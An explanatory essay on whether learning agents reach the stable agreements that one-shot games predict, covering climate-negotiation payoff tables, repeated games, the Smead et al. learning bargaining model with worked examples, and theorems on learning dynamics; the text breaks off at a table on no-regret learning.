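# Whether learning agents reach the cooperative agreements that one-shot games predict

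## The question and the games used to ask it

In game theory, an agreement is stable if no party would gain by breaking it alone. Proving that such an agreement exists does not show that the parties will reach it. They may start far apart, adjust to one another, and settle on a worse outcome that is also stable. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which stable outcome a group reaches. It arises when states bargain over a treaty and when AI agents have to agree on a common rule.

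Climate talks are the usual example. By the early 2010s, countries had been negotiating under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change for about twenty years without producing a robust agreement. Economists had built many models of the talks, and a good number of these had a solution, meaning a set of emission cuts that would hold once countries had adopted it. In *A Bargaining Game Analysis of International Climate Negotiations*, Smead, Sandler and colleagues (2014) inferred that the obstacle may be reaching a solution rather than the lack of one, and built a bargaining model with learning countries to examine the idea. The Paris Agreement followed a year later and has 195 signatories, but as Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation*, each country sets its own pledge and the pledges are not legally binding.

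The inference holds only if a stable agreement existed. In some models of the same talks there is none, so selection plays no part in the failure. The inference therefore depends on which game the countries are playing.

### The basic terms

A game is any situation in which what is best for one agent, called a player, depends on what other players do. A payoff is a number that shows how highly a player ranks an outcome. In the simplest games only the order of payoffs matters, so a payoff of 4 is better than a payoff of 2 without being twice as good. A strategy is a complete plan for how to respond to anything the other players might do. When everyone moves only once and at the same time, a strategy is a single choice. A one-shot game is a game analysed this way, with no history and no learning.

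A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others have chosen. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best reply to the others. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changed its choice alone would be worse off. Suppose two people divide a cake by naming their shares at the same time, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole cake. If each demands the whole cake, neither can do better by changing its own demand, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is not strict, because either could ask for less and still get nothing. Strictness matters for learning because it gives each player a reason to keep its choice even when it is slightly unsure what the others will do.

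An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Pareto-optimality is separate from stability. Players can be stuck at an equilibrium that they all dislike, or reach a Pareto-optimal outcome and fail to stay there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats equilibrium concepts as tools for analysis, not as predictions of what an observer will see. Saying that one-shot analysis "predicts" an outcome is therefore shorthand for saying that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The shorthand is safest when the game has only one equilibrium.

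### Four games and what one-shot analysis predicts

DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, examined all 144 games in which two countries each choose to abate or to pollute and rank the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). They kept the 25 in which both countries prefer joint abatement to joint pollution and each country's pollution harms the other. The three games that writers on climate invoke most often are among these 25. In the tables, Row's payoff comes first and E marks a Nash equilibrium.

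The Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column abates | Column pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Row abates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row pollutes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 (E) |

Row and Column each do better by polluting, whatever the other country does, so polluting is a dominant strategy. One-shot analysis therefore predicts that both will pollute. This is the game's only equilibrium, so there is no problem of selecting between equilibria. Both countries would prefer joint abatement, and mutual pollution is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. But if they agreed to abate, each would have a reason to cheat.

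The stag hunt:

| | Column abates | Column pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Row abates | 4, 4 (E) | 1, 3 |
| Row pollutes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 (E) |

The name comes from a story. In the version told in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose sight of each other while hunting a stag. Neither can catch the stag alone, but either can give up and catch a hare. If only one gives up, the hunter who keeps hunting the stag gets nothing. In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* also allows versions in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts the stag, as in the climate table.

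This game differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in the order of the top two payoffs, but that changes the prediction. Joint abatement and joint pollution are now both strict equilibria, so under one-shot analysis either would last once reached, because a country would lose by switching alone. Joint abatement is better for both countries. Joint pollution is safer for a country that is unsure what the other will do, since polluting can never bring its worst payoff. An equilibrium that is safer in this sense is called risk-dominant.

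Chicken:

| | Column abates | Column pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Row abates | 3, 3 | 2, 4 (E) |
| Row pollutes | 4, 2 (E) | 1, 1 |

Here joint pollution is the worst outcome for both countries, so each would rather abate alone than let it happen. In each of the two equilibria, one country pollutes while the other abates. Joint abatement is Pareto-optimal but unstable, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by polluting instead. DeCanio and Fremstad note that two very cautious countries would both abate to avoid their worst outcome, but that a more ruthless rival could exploit this caution. CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem*, a textbook treatment of the same game with China and the United States as players, says each country is likely to wait to see whether the other will move first.

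The fourth game is a coordination game with conflicting preferences. Two parties must each adopt format A or format B. Both want to match, but Row prefers to match on A and Column on B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Column adopts A | Column adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Row adopts A | 2, 1 (E) | 0, 0 |
| Row adopts B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 (E) |

Both matches are strict equilibria and both are Pareto-optimal. Unlike the stag hunt, this game has no outcome that everyone prefers, so a mediator has none to point to. Each party has a reason to hold out for its own format, even though holding out may leave both with nothing.

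One-shot game theory therefore makes no general prediction about whether countries will cooperate. Across DeCanio and Fremstad's 25 games, joint abatement is the only equilibrium in eight and joint pollution the only one in three. In ten more, the single equilibrium has one country polluting while the other abates, and two games have no equilibrium unless countries choose at random. Only the stag hunt and Chicken have more than one equilibrium. The problem of selecting among equilibria is more common than this count suggests, because games with two countries and two options each are about the smallest possible. When countries choose how much to cut, every division of the effort that exactly meets a common target can be an equilibrium, as in Smead and colleagues' model.

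Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits the climate. *Transforming Climate Dilemmas from Tragedy to Cooperation* (2021) describes how a change in the way countries rank the outcomes turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt or into Chicken. DeCanio and Fremstad favour the stag hunt. They argue that a single major economy carrying on as usual would eventually wreck the climate for everyone, itself included, so free riding cannot be its best outcome. This is fairly persuasive for China and the United States, which produced 25 and 18 per cent of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide in 2009, but much less so for a country whose own emissions make no visible difference. DeCanio and Fremstad also concede that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the right table if governments care more about gaining on their rivals than about anything else.

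### Playing once, learning, and punishing

CORE Econ predicts that two countries in a stag hunt may both stay stuck polluting if each expects the other to continue because it always has. A game played once has no past behaviour, so this prediction relies on a rule for how countries form expectations, which the payoff table does not contain. DeCanio and Fremstad add something similar when they extend the stag hunt to many countries. If fewer than a critical number of countries abate at the start, polluting gives each country a higher payoff and all of them eventually drift to pollution; if more do, all drift to abatement. The payoffs determine the critical number, but the drift is an assumption about how countries adjust.

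Learning, in the sense that matters for equilibrium selection, means using the past as evidence of what others will do. A country that has watched its neighbour pollute for ten years predicts that the neighbour will pollute again this year and chooses its best reply to that prediction. It does not try to punish the neighbour or consider how its own choice this year will affect the neighbour's choice next year.

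A repeated-game strategy instead uses the past to change what the other players find worth doing. In a repeated game, the players face the same decision again and again, and the rules stay the same while the history grows (Rasmusen, 2005, *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*). A strategy can make today's choice depend on that history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. A player could adopt either strategy before the first round even if it already knew everything about its opponent and had nothing to learn.

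From outside, the two can look alike, since both a learner and a tit-for-tat player may answer pollution with pollution. The Prisoner's Dilemma separates them. A learner who forecasts the other side and makes its best reply for the current round will pollute whatever it forecasts, so no amount of this kind of learning leads to cooperation. Grim can sustain it. Suppose the payoffs in the first table are real amounts, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next round relative to the present one. Against a partner who plays grim, abating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Abating is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. In the stag hunt it is the other way round: nobody needs the threat of punishment to keep joint abatement going, and what the players have learned to expect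 may decide whether they ever get there. (Some agents can learn repeated-game strategies, which blurs the line in practice but not in principle.)

The arithmetic for grim is one case of a general result called the folk theorem, because nobody is sure who found it first. If a game repeats with no known last round and the players give enough weight to the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more on average than the others could hold it to by punishing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is essential that the players not know which round is last. If both know, they will defect in that round, since no punishment can follow. That removes the threat from the round before, so they will defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

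People often cite the folk theorem as good news for treaties, and in one respect it is. No world government can force a state to comply with a treaty (Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 when compliance proved costly), so it helps if the members can carry out a threat themselves. In Harstad's worked example, countries keep to the ideal level of effort if the discount factor δ is at least one half. Below that, the treaty has to require less effort.

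But the theorem makes the selection problem larger. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma had a single equilibrium. The repeated version keeps that one, because polluting for ever is a best reply to a partner who pollutes for ever, and adds countless others. These include permanent joint abatement, arrangements in which the countries take turns at polluting, and lopsided ones in which one country cheats every fifth year and the other tolerates it. Harstad acknowledges that it is unclear which of these equilibria deserves attention. One approach he describes is to suppose that the talks let countries coordinate on a good equilibrium, and then to study the best one available. That is a reasonable way to find the most a treaty could achieve, but it assumes that the parties get there instead of testing whether they do.

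### How a shared standard resembles a treaty

A shared standard is a rule or format that benefits each agent because the others follow it too. Examples include driving on the left and a message format that two AI agents can both read. Like a treaty, a standard is worth adopting only if enough others adopt it, and usually more than one version would work.

Treaties and standards differ in what happens to a party that leaves. A country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from the remaining members' emission cuts, whereas a driver who switches to the other side of the road gets no benefit from everyone else's good order. DeCanio and Fremstad's second condition captures this difference. They set aside several pure coordination games because a polluter in those games would do better if the other side also polluted, which makes no sense for emissions but is expected for formats. So a standard,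 once adopted, may give nobody a reason to cheat, whereas a treaty does give one whenever the underlying game is a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. A treaty in a stag hunt behaves more like a standard. Some proposals for climate treaties try to create this situation by reserving benefits for members, such as shared technology or trade advantages, so that countries do better by staying than by leaving.

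A group can settle on a poor result even when no one has to worry about cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two habits that drivers can follow at traffic lights. In some cities they race through on yellow and pause when the light turns green. In others they slow down on yellow and set off at once on green. Either way, it is dangerous for one driver to break the local habit. The second habit clears turning traffic faster, but the first is more common.

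Agents can also bring incompatible standards to their first meeting. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, fine-tuned one language model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as American rules require, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. In simulations, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Neither model had anything to gain from the clash. The experimenters created it deliberately, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it would happen on real roads.

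As Hammond and colleagues argue, communication would remove most such failures. If all agents want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. This argument depends on identical preferences. In the fourth table, Row prefers format A and Column prefers format B, so each would rather announce its own choice than follow the other's.

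## A bargaining model in which countries learn from each other's demands

Countries that have to share out a limit on emissions face a similar difficulty, because each wants a deal but wants the others to make the larger cuts. In Northeastern University's *How climate talks can be more successful*, Rory Smead said that all countries in a sense want to solve the climate problem but disagree about how. He and his co-authors therefore started from the Nash demand game instead of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The cake division described earlier is the two-player version of the Nash game. They extended the game to any number of countries and ran it as an agent-based model, a computer program in which each simulated country follows a fixed rule and the researchers observe how the negotiation ends.

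### The payoffs and the two kinds of equilibrium

Each country names a demand, d, between 0 and 1. This is the share of its business-as-usual emissions that it wants to keep, so a demand of 1 means no cut, 0.6 means a cut of 40 per cent, and 0 means no emissions at all. Each country also has a size, s, because the same demand from a large emitter puts more carbon into the air. Total emissions are the sum of s × d over all countries. The target, T, is the fraction of total business-as-usual emissions that a deal may allow. A country's payoff is

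- d, if total emissions are at or below the target;
- δd, if they are above it.

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its demand that a country still gets if the talks fail. With δ = 0.1, a country that demands 0.6 gets 0.6 if the talks succeed and 0.06 if they fail. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the repeated game, which was the weight on future rounds.)

In an agreement equilibrium, the demands exactly use up the target and every country demands more than δ. A country that lowered its demand would get less. If it raised its demand, it would break the agreement and get at most δ, by demanding 1. Either change makes it worse off, so the equilibrium is strict. There are infinitely many of these equilibria. For example, if T = 0.5, three countries of equal size can settle on demands of 0.5 each, or on 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2.

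In the disagreement equilibrium, every country demands 1. In the same three-country example, demands may add up to at most 1.5. If two countries demand 1, they already exceed that limit, so the talks fail even if the third gives up all its emissions. Whatever the third country demands, its payoff is δ times that demand, which is highest at 1. This equilibrium is strict too. It exists whenever the gap between business as usual and the target is more than any one country could close.

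Disagreement is a strict equilibrium only because a country still earns more by demanding more after the talks have failed. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, point out that the standard bargaining game has a constant payoff for failure, and they restored this feature when they turned the model by Smead and colleagues into a laboratory game. With a constant payoff, a country in failed talks could lower its demand without reducing its payoff. In the original model it would lose by doing so, so every country moves towards business as usual once it expects failure. This assumption is reasonable for emissions, since a government that expects no treaty has little reason to hold back its industry.

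Agreement is stable in the model because of a more debatable assumption, that the payoff drops sharply at the target. A country that exceeds its share even slightly ruins the deal for everyone, including itself, so it can't free ride on the others' cuts. If the others kept to their cuts after one country had cheated, and damage rose only gradually with emissions, a country could gain by cheating and the game would be closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model therefore assumes that a stable agreement exists, and can be used to test whether countries that learn from one another will find it.

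### How the countries learn

A negotiation runs over many rounds. In each round, all countries announce their demands at once, see each other's demands, and may change their own for the next round. The learning rule is a form of fictitious play, in which each agent forecasts the others' choices from their past choices and plays its best reply to the forecast. In the traditional form, an agent assumes that the others pick at random, in fixed proportions, from their past choices. Smead and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which each country expects every other country to demand the average of that country's past demands.

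To find its best reply, a country adds up what it expects the others to emit and subtracts the total from the target. If the remainder is worth more than δ to it, it demands exactly that much, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise, it sees no deal worth saving and demands 1. No country considers a demand below δ, because it would get δ if the talks failed. The opening demands are random numbers between δ and 1.

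The examples from here on apply the paper's rules by hand, with T = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, and do not appear in the paper. Suppose three countries of equal size open at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Round | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total (target 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

After the first round, A sees that B and C together demand 1.1, which leaves 0.4, so it demands 0.4. B and C reason in the same way. The total was 0.3 too high, but each country cuts its demand by 0.3, so together they cut three times as much as needed. In the third round, each country looks at the averages of the first two. A expects 0.45 from B and 0.35 from C, which leaves 0.7, so it returns to its first demand, as do B and C. By the fourth round, the averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. These add up to exactly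 the target, so no country has any reason to change its demand again.

A opened 0.1 above B and was still 0.1 above B at the end. As long as no country reaches the limits of its range, the learning rule raises or lowers every country's average by the same amount, so the gaps between the openings remain in the agreement. A tough opening therefore gets a country a better deal if the talks succeed, although talks fail because of tough openings. Countries in the model don't exploit this because their openings are random, but real negotiators might.

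### How high countries can open before the talks collapse

Now suppose all the countries open at 0.6. If there are three, each sees the other two demanding a total of 1.2, which leaves 0.3. They all drop to 0.3, return to 0.6, and then settle at 0.5. If there are eight, the target total is 4, and each country sees the other seven demanding a total of 4.2, so no country can bring the total under 4 on its own. All eight therefore demand 1 in the second round, which raises every average, and they stay at 1.

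The opening demand was the same in both groups, and so was the target in proportion to their emissions. The critical level for identical openings follows from the best reply. If n countries of equal size all open at d, each one sees the others demanding (n − 1)d, and the room left for it is Tn − (n − 1)d. It makes an offer only if this room is at least δ. (At exactly δ, it gains nothing over failure.) Rearranging gives the highest opening at which a country will still try to save the deal:

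d = (Tn − δ)/(n − 1)

For three countries this is 1.4/2 = 0.70. For eight it is 3.9/7, or about 0.557, and it approaches T, which is 0.5, as the number of countries grows. The formula can also be written as T + (T − δ)/(n − 1), which makes the reason clearer. A country whose fair share is T can give up at most T − δ before failure becomes just as good. That amount has to cover the excess of all the other countries, so each can have less excess when there are more of them.

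Countries that open below the threshold can still fail to reach a deal, because the formula covers only the first reply. Eight countries that open at 0.55, for example, are below the threshold and drop to 0.15 in the second round. Their average demand over the two rounds is 0.35, which seems to leave each country room for its full emissions, so they all demand 1 in the third round. That raises the average to 0.567. Each country now sees too little room for an offer, so from the fourth round on they all give up and demand 1.

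The cause is the same overcorrection as in the three-country example. Each country tries to close the whole gap by itself, so eight countries close it eight times over. Even when they open at 0.51, barely above the target, their next demands are 0.43, 0.71, 0.15, 0.85, 0.29, 0.57 and 0.49 before they reach 0.50 in the ninth round. The swings shrink because each new round counts for less in a longer average, but the group has to get through the early rounds first. Very low opening demands can be just as harmful. If all eight open at 0.3, each sees room for its full emissions and demands 1. The average jumps to 0.65, and the talks collapse even though the opening demands were well within the target.

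### What the simulations found

In their simulations, Smead and colleagues set the target at half of business-as-usual emissions and counted a negotiation as successful if it came within 1 per cent of the target in 100 rounds. In a typical run, the countries started far apart, reacted strongly in the first few rounds, and then settled quickly into either agreement or breakdown.

The chance of success fell steeply as the number of countries rose. With eight countries of equal size, about 20 per cent of negotiations succeeded. The threshold accounts for much of this fall. Openings spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 average 0.55, which is well below the threshold for three countries, almost level with it for eight and equal to it for nine. With more than nine countries, the average opening is too high. Chance can still produce a moderate set of openings, but this becomes less likely as the group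 grows, because the average of many openings is rarely far from 0.55. This explanation is only approximate, since the formula assumes identical openings and the simulated countries start at different levels.

A higher δ, meaning that countries lose less if talks fail, makes agreement harder in two ways. It lowers the threshold, because countries give up sooner, and it raises the average opening demand, because it rules out the lowest ones. If δ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold for eight countries falls from 0.557 to 0.543, while the average opening demand rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The threshold barely moves because the formula divides the change in δ by the number of other countries. Smead and colleagues likewise conclude that small changes in how bad governments think failure would be would probably not be enough, and that only dramatic changes would alter the odds of agreement much.

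They also tried limiting the opening demands. Ruling out the highest openings raised the success rate, as the threshold would suggest. Ruling out the lowest as well could raise it further, perhaps because very low demands lead the other countries to claim too much, as in the example of eight countries opening at 0.3. A related model supports both findings. Chalmers University of Technology, announcing work by its doctoral student Vilhelm Verendel, reported that agreement was easier when extreme positions were ruled out, whether a refusal to cut emissions at all or an opening at very low emissions.

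### Why unequal countries do better

Groups of unequal countries reached agreement more often than groups of equals. Smead and colleagues kept eight players but made two of them larger than the other six, which were equal in size. The last two columns of this table, which are not from their paper, give the highest common opening at which a large or a small country would still make an offer. Adjusted for a country's size, the formula for this threshold is T + w(T − δ)/(1 − w), where w is the country's share of total emissions.

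| Share of emissions from the two largest | Success rate | Threshold, large country | Threshold, small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (all equal) | 0.198 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| 40% | 0.217 | 0.600 | 0.544 |
| 50% | 0.289 | 0.633 | 0.536 |
| 66% | 0.614 | 0.697 | 0.524 |

A large country can close a wider gap by itself, so it keeps negotiating after the small ones give up. The paper's own explanation is that unequal sizes constrain how the negotiation can develop, and that a game with less flexible players resembles one with fewer players.

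That does not fully explain why the success rate more than doubles between the last two rows. Another part of the reason may be how much of the target is left for the large pair once all six small countries demand 1. If the small countries produce half of all emissions, they use up the target, and the large pair would have to stop emitting altogether. If they produce only 34 per cent, they leave 16 per cent for the large pair, which can each demand 0.24. That is better than the 0.1 they would get from failure, so the deal still holds.

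Suppose all eight countries first demand 0.6, the level at which eight equal countries collapse at once, but two of them together produce 66 per cent of emissions. The small countries give up and demand 1. The large ones lower their demands to 0.30 and then to 0.24, and in the third round the total is exactly on target. After a few more swings, the large countries settle at about 0.34 and the small ones at about 0.82.

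Large countries also made the deeper cuts in the simulated agreements. Six countries with sizes from 1 to 6 negotiated 10,000 times and reached agreement 5,414 times. Their average final demands in the successful negotiations were as follows.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.545 | 0.510 | 0.473 | 0.426 |

In the simulated agreements, the smallest country cut its emissions by about 31 per cent on average and the largest by about 57 per cent. The rules do not refer to fairness, wealth or past emissions. The difference arises because a small country would have to change its demand enormously to close a given gap between total emissions and the target. When total emissions are too high, the necessary cut often takes its demand below δ, so it gives up and demands 1. When they are well below the target, it has room to demand 1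 anyway. Both cases raise small countries' demands, so a deal requires large countries to lower theirs. Smead and colleagues conclude that large emitters should expect to make proportionally larger commitments if talks are to succeed. This is correct for the simulated agreements, but the averages exclude failed negotiations, so they cannot show how much a large country would improve the odds of a deal by offering more.

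### Cuts agreed before the talks

Countries sometimes make commitments in smaller groups before a global conference. Smead and colleagues represent such a side deal as a lower ceiling on demands. A country that has promised a 20 per cent cut can never demand more than 0.8. They tested this in 10,000 negotiations among eight countries, two of which each produced a quarter of all emissions. In a second version, the countries that made early cuts also raised the lowest demand they would accept, as they might if they felt they had already done their part.

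| Cut before the talks | Success rate | Success rate if minimum demands also rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| 10% by the two largest | 0.392 | 0.253 |
| 10% by the six smallest | 0.444 | 0.350 |
| 5% by all eight | 0.406 | 0.282 |
| 20% by the two largest | 0.548 | 0.240 |
| 20% by the six smallest | 0.713 | 0.530 |
| 10% by all eight | 0.597 | 0.287 |

Each group produces half of the emissions, so the changes in the last three rows all reduce the largest possible total by the same amount. They also lower the size-weighted average opening from 0.55 to 0.50. The threshold therefore explains why all three help, but the differences between them must have another cause.

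A likely explanation is that small countries give up first. At full emissions, the six small countries use up the whole target and leave the large ones nothing. With a ceiling of 0.8, they use only 40 per cent of business-as-usual emissions, and the large countries can complete the deal by demanding 0.2 each, twice what they would get from failure. A ceiling on the large countries does not stop the small ones from using up the target. This would also explain why the 10 per cent cut by the small countries achieves so much less than the 20 per cent cut. With a ceiling of 0.9, the small countries leave the large ones just 0.1 each, the same as they would get from failure.

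Higher minimum demands do the most harm when the large countries adopt them. Raising a large country's minimum from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower its threshold from 0.633 to 0.567, while the same change would lower a small country's threshold by only 0.018. The large countries lose flexibility that might have saved the deal, and because they no longer make low opening demands, much of the benefit of the ceiling disappears. After a 20 per cent cut by the two largest, the success rate is 0.240, lower than with no early cut. For the six smallest, the early cut still helps a good deal even when their minimum demands rise.

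### Whether so simple a model can guide policy

Based on these results, Smead and colleagues recommend that countries make side agreements outside the United Nations talks and bring them into the talks, as long as these agreements lower the most a country may ask for without raising the least it will accept. They also recommend that negotiators look for ways to bring opening demands closer to the target. Cheaper clean energy would help by making countries more willing to consider deep cuts. The model also gives a reason to think that meetings of small groups, such as the G8 and G20 summits, could support the United Nations process, which some observers had feared they would undermine.

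The paper's main example of a side agreement is one between the United States and China, but its results only partly support this example. Early cuts by the two largest emitters helped less than equivalent cuts by the others, and were harmful when minimum demands rose with them. In an interview with Northeastern University, Smead instead favoured having the rest of the world work out a possible agreement first and then invite China and the United States to join. That approach fits the simulations better. It might also help by reducing the number of players, if the rest of the world negotiates as one bloc, though the early-cut simulations did not test this.

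A year before the model appeared, Madani (2013) argued in *Modeling international climate change negotiations more responsibly* that some models are too simple to provide useful policy advice. He criticized the two-country games that DeCanio and Fremstad had examined. He agreed with them that the Prisoner's Dilemma might not be the best description of climate talks, but thought that gaps in their analysis limited its usefulness for policy. Following the statisticians Box and Draper, he wrote that all models are wrong in some respect, and that the practical question is how wrong a model can be before it stops being useful.

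Smead and colleagues, citing Madani, warn readers to treat their policy lessons with caution. Their model includes some things that a two-country table leaves out, such as larger groups, demands of any size and a process of adjustment. But it has no domestic politics or enforcement, and every country accepts the same target from the start. A side deal binds its members simply because the program does not let them exceed it. They defend this simplicity by arguing that more detailed treaty models are mostly used to find out whether a stable agreement exists, and that the added detail can hide obstacles to reaching one.

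That defence works well for the paper's central claim, that countries can miss a stable agreement they would all prefer to failure, because one clear example is enough to show this and the model produces many. The defence works less well for the recommendations. The success rates depend on the choice of target, the value of δ and random openings, so a figure such as 0.713 is not an estimate of the odds of success at a real conference. The directions of the effects are more believable where they follow from simple arithmetic, as with the number of countries. The ranking of side deals depends on more particular features of the model, and when Gosnell and Tavoni tested side deals with people, they found no conclusive evidence that the deals helped.

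Two of the paper's broader claims go further than the simulations can support. The first is that replacing a single grand bargain with a collection of national pledges would be unlikely to change the outcome. The model does not distinguish between the two procedures, so it cannot show that the difference is unimportant. The second is that success was doubtful unless conditions changed dramatically, because simulated groups that reach agreement usually do so quickly, whereas the real talks had already lasted two decades. This reasoning equates rounds of the program with rounds of diplomacy, and it assumes that governments predict one another's demands by averaging past ones, without considering how others will respond to the same information. More sophisticated reasoning would not necessarily help. It raises the risk of catastrophe in the model that Verendel, Johansson and Lindgren present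 in *Strategic reasoning and bargaining in catastrophic climate change games*.

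## How the result depends on the way agents learn and reason

In Smead and colleagues' model, countries predict each other's demands by averaging past ones. This rule may be why their talks break down, in which case a better one would lead them to agreement. Game theorists have long studied the broader question of whether any learning rule leads players to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

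Fictitious play reaches equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but in 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a game in which it never settles. Each player has three options, arranged in a circle. Row gets 1 if both choose the same option, Column gets 1 if it chooses the option after Row's, and all other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal chances. Under fictitious play, Row copies Column's most frequent past choice, while Column chooses the option after Row's most frequent one, so their choices keep cycling through the options. Each pair of choices lasts longer than the one before, because a longer past takes more new rounds to outweigh, so even the average frequencies never settle.

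Fictitious play is an uncoupled rule, meaning that the way a player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. A government must learn this way if it sees its neighbours' demands but knows only what a deal is worth to itself. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that for every uncoupled dynamic, there is a game with a single equilibrium that the dynamic fails to reach.

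Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, however, that if players experiment at random and remember the last two rounds, uncoupled play can be certain to reach a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random) wherever one exists. Bargaining games have pure equilibria, so the result applies to them, but the search can be very slow. Under one rule that works, a player repeats its choice if nobody changed theirs between the last two rounds and its own was a best reply. Otherwise, it picks at random. Suppose three equal countries follow this rule in the bargaining game of the last section, with a target of half of normal emissions and δ = 0.1, and can demand only multiples of 0.1. They have 73 ways to use up the target exactly and one disagreement equilibrium, so they would almost certainly end in agreement. By a rough calculation, this would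 take three countries about 13,500 rounds on average, and eight countries more than two billion.

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) considered every dynamic, uncoupled or not, in which the players' current strategies determine what they do next, without chance or memory. They found a game in which none of these dynamics reaches an equilibrium from every starting point. The game has two players with three options each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all strategy pairs is a solid body with no hole through it, so a dynamic that carried every starting point smoothly onto the loop would have to squeeze that body onto a ring, which is impossible without tearing it. The journal version, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, gives the game's payoffs.

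Loops of this sort depend on coincidences among the payoffs that almost all games lack. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof needs both these coincidences and a demanding definition of convergence. Without them, convergent dynamics exist. The simplest moves the players straight towards a chosen equilibrium. The players must therefore already know an equilibrium, and computer scientists have no efficient general method for finding one. Biggar et al. conjecture that every dynamic that always converges has a similar flaw, which makes even a single step too hard to compute. In a bargaining game this dynamic has a second drawback, because someone has to choose the equilibrium beforehand and the parties are bargaining over that very choice.

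These negative results all concern the worst case. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players relative to the number of options each has, a simple dynamic reaches a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one.

### Why agreement is more fragile than breakdown

The theorems therefore do not explain the failed talks in Smead and colleagues' model, because those talks converge to the disagreement equilibrium. Talks could fail every time even under a learning rule that always leads to an equilibrium.

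Agreement and disagreement are both strict equilibria in that model, and a strict equilibrium usually survives small errors in the players' forecasts. Disagreement does survive them, because a country demands 1 whether it expects each of the others to demand 0.95 or 1.

Agreement lacks this protection, because demands can take any value and the best reply shifts with every change in the forecast. Countries therefore overcorrect, as described earlier. If n equal countries each demand e too much and reply only to the last round, each will demand (n − 1)e too little in the next. With eight countries, the error grows sevenfold each round unless averaging dampens it.

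The next table compares three ways of revising demands, worked out by hand for eight equal countries with the same target and δ. In the last column, countries take turns and reply to the latest demands.

| Common opening demand | All reply to past averages | All reply to the last round | One country revises at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Breakdown | Breakdown | Agreement |
| 0.51 | Agreement | Breakdown | Agreement |
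| 0.55 | Breakdown | Breakdown | Agreement |
| 0.60 | Breakdown | Breakdown | Breakdown |

The learning rule causes some of the breakdowns. At 0.55, the eight countries fail under averaging only because they all try to close the same gap at once. If one country moves first, it cuts its demand to 0.15, the total meets the target, and the other seven have no reason to change. At 0.60, no country can close the gap alone, so taking turns does not help.

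If countries take turns, the first to move makes the whole cut while the others keep 0.55 each, so every country would rather wait. This is close to a game of Chicken, and taking turns may replace the overcorrection with delay.

### Learning without regret

Some learning rules come with a weaker guarantee that holds in every game. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the same choice in every past round, with the others' play unchanged. A no-regret rule ensures that the average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run. For example, a player can give each option a weight, raise the weights of options that would have done well, and choose at random in proportion to the weights.

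If all players use no-regret learning rules, the long-run record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint outcomes in which no player could have done better on average by sticking to a single choice. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other patterns.

Take three equal countries, again with a target of 0.5 and δ = 0.1. In six rounds out of ten they all demand 0.5 and the talks succeed. In the other four they all demand 0.6 and the talks fail, so each gets 0.06. The countries could have tried these fixed demands instead:

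| What one country does | Its average payoff |
|---|---|
| Follows the pattern | 0.324 |
| Always demands 0.5 | 0.320 |
| Always demands 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Always demands 1 | 0.100 |

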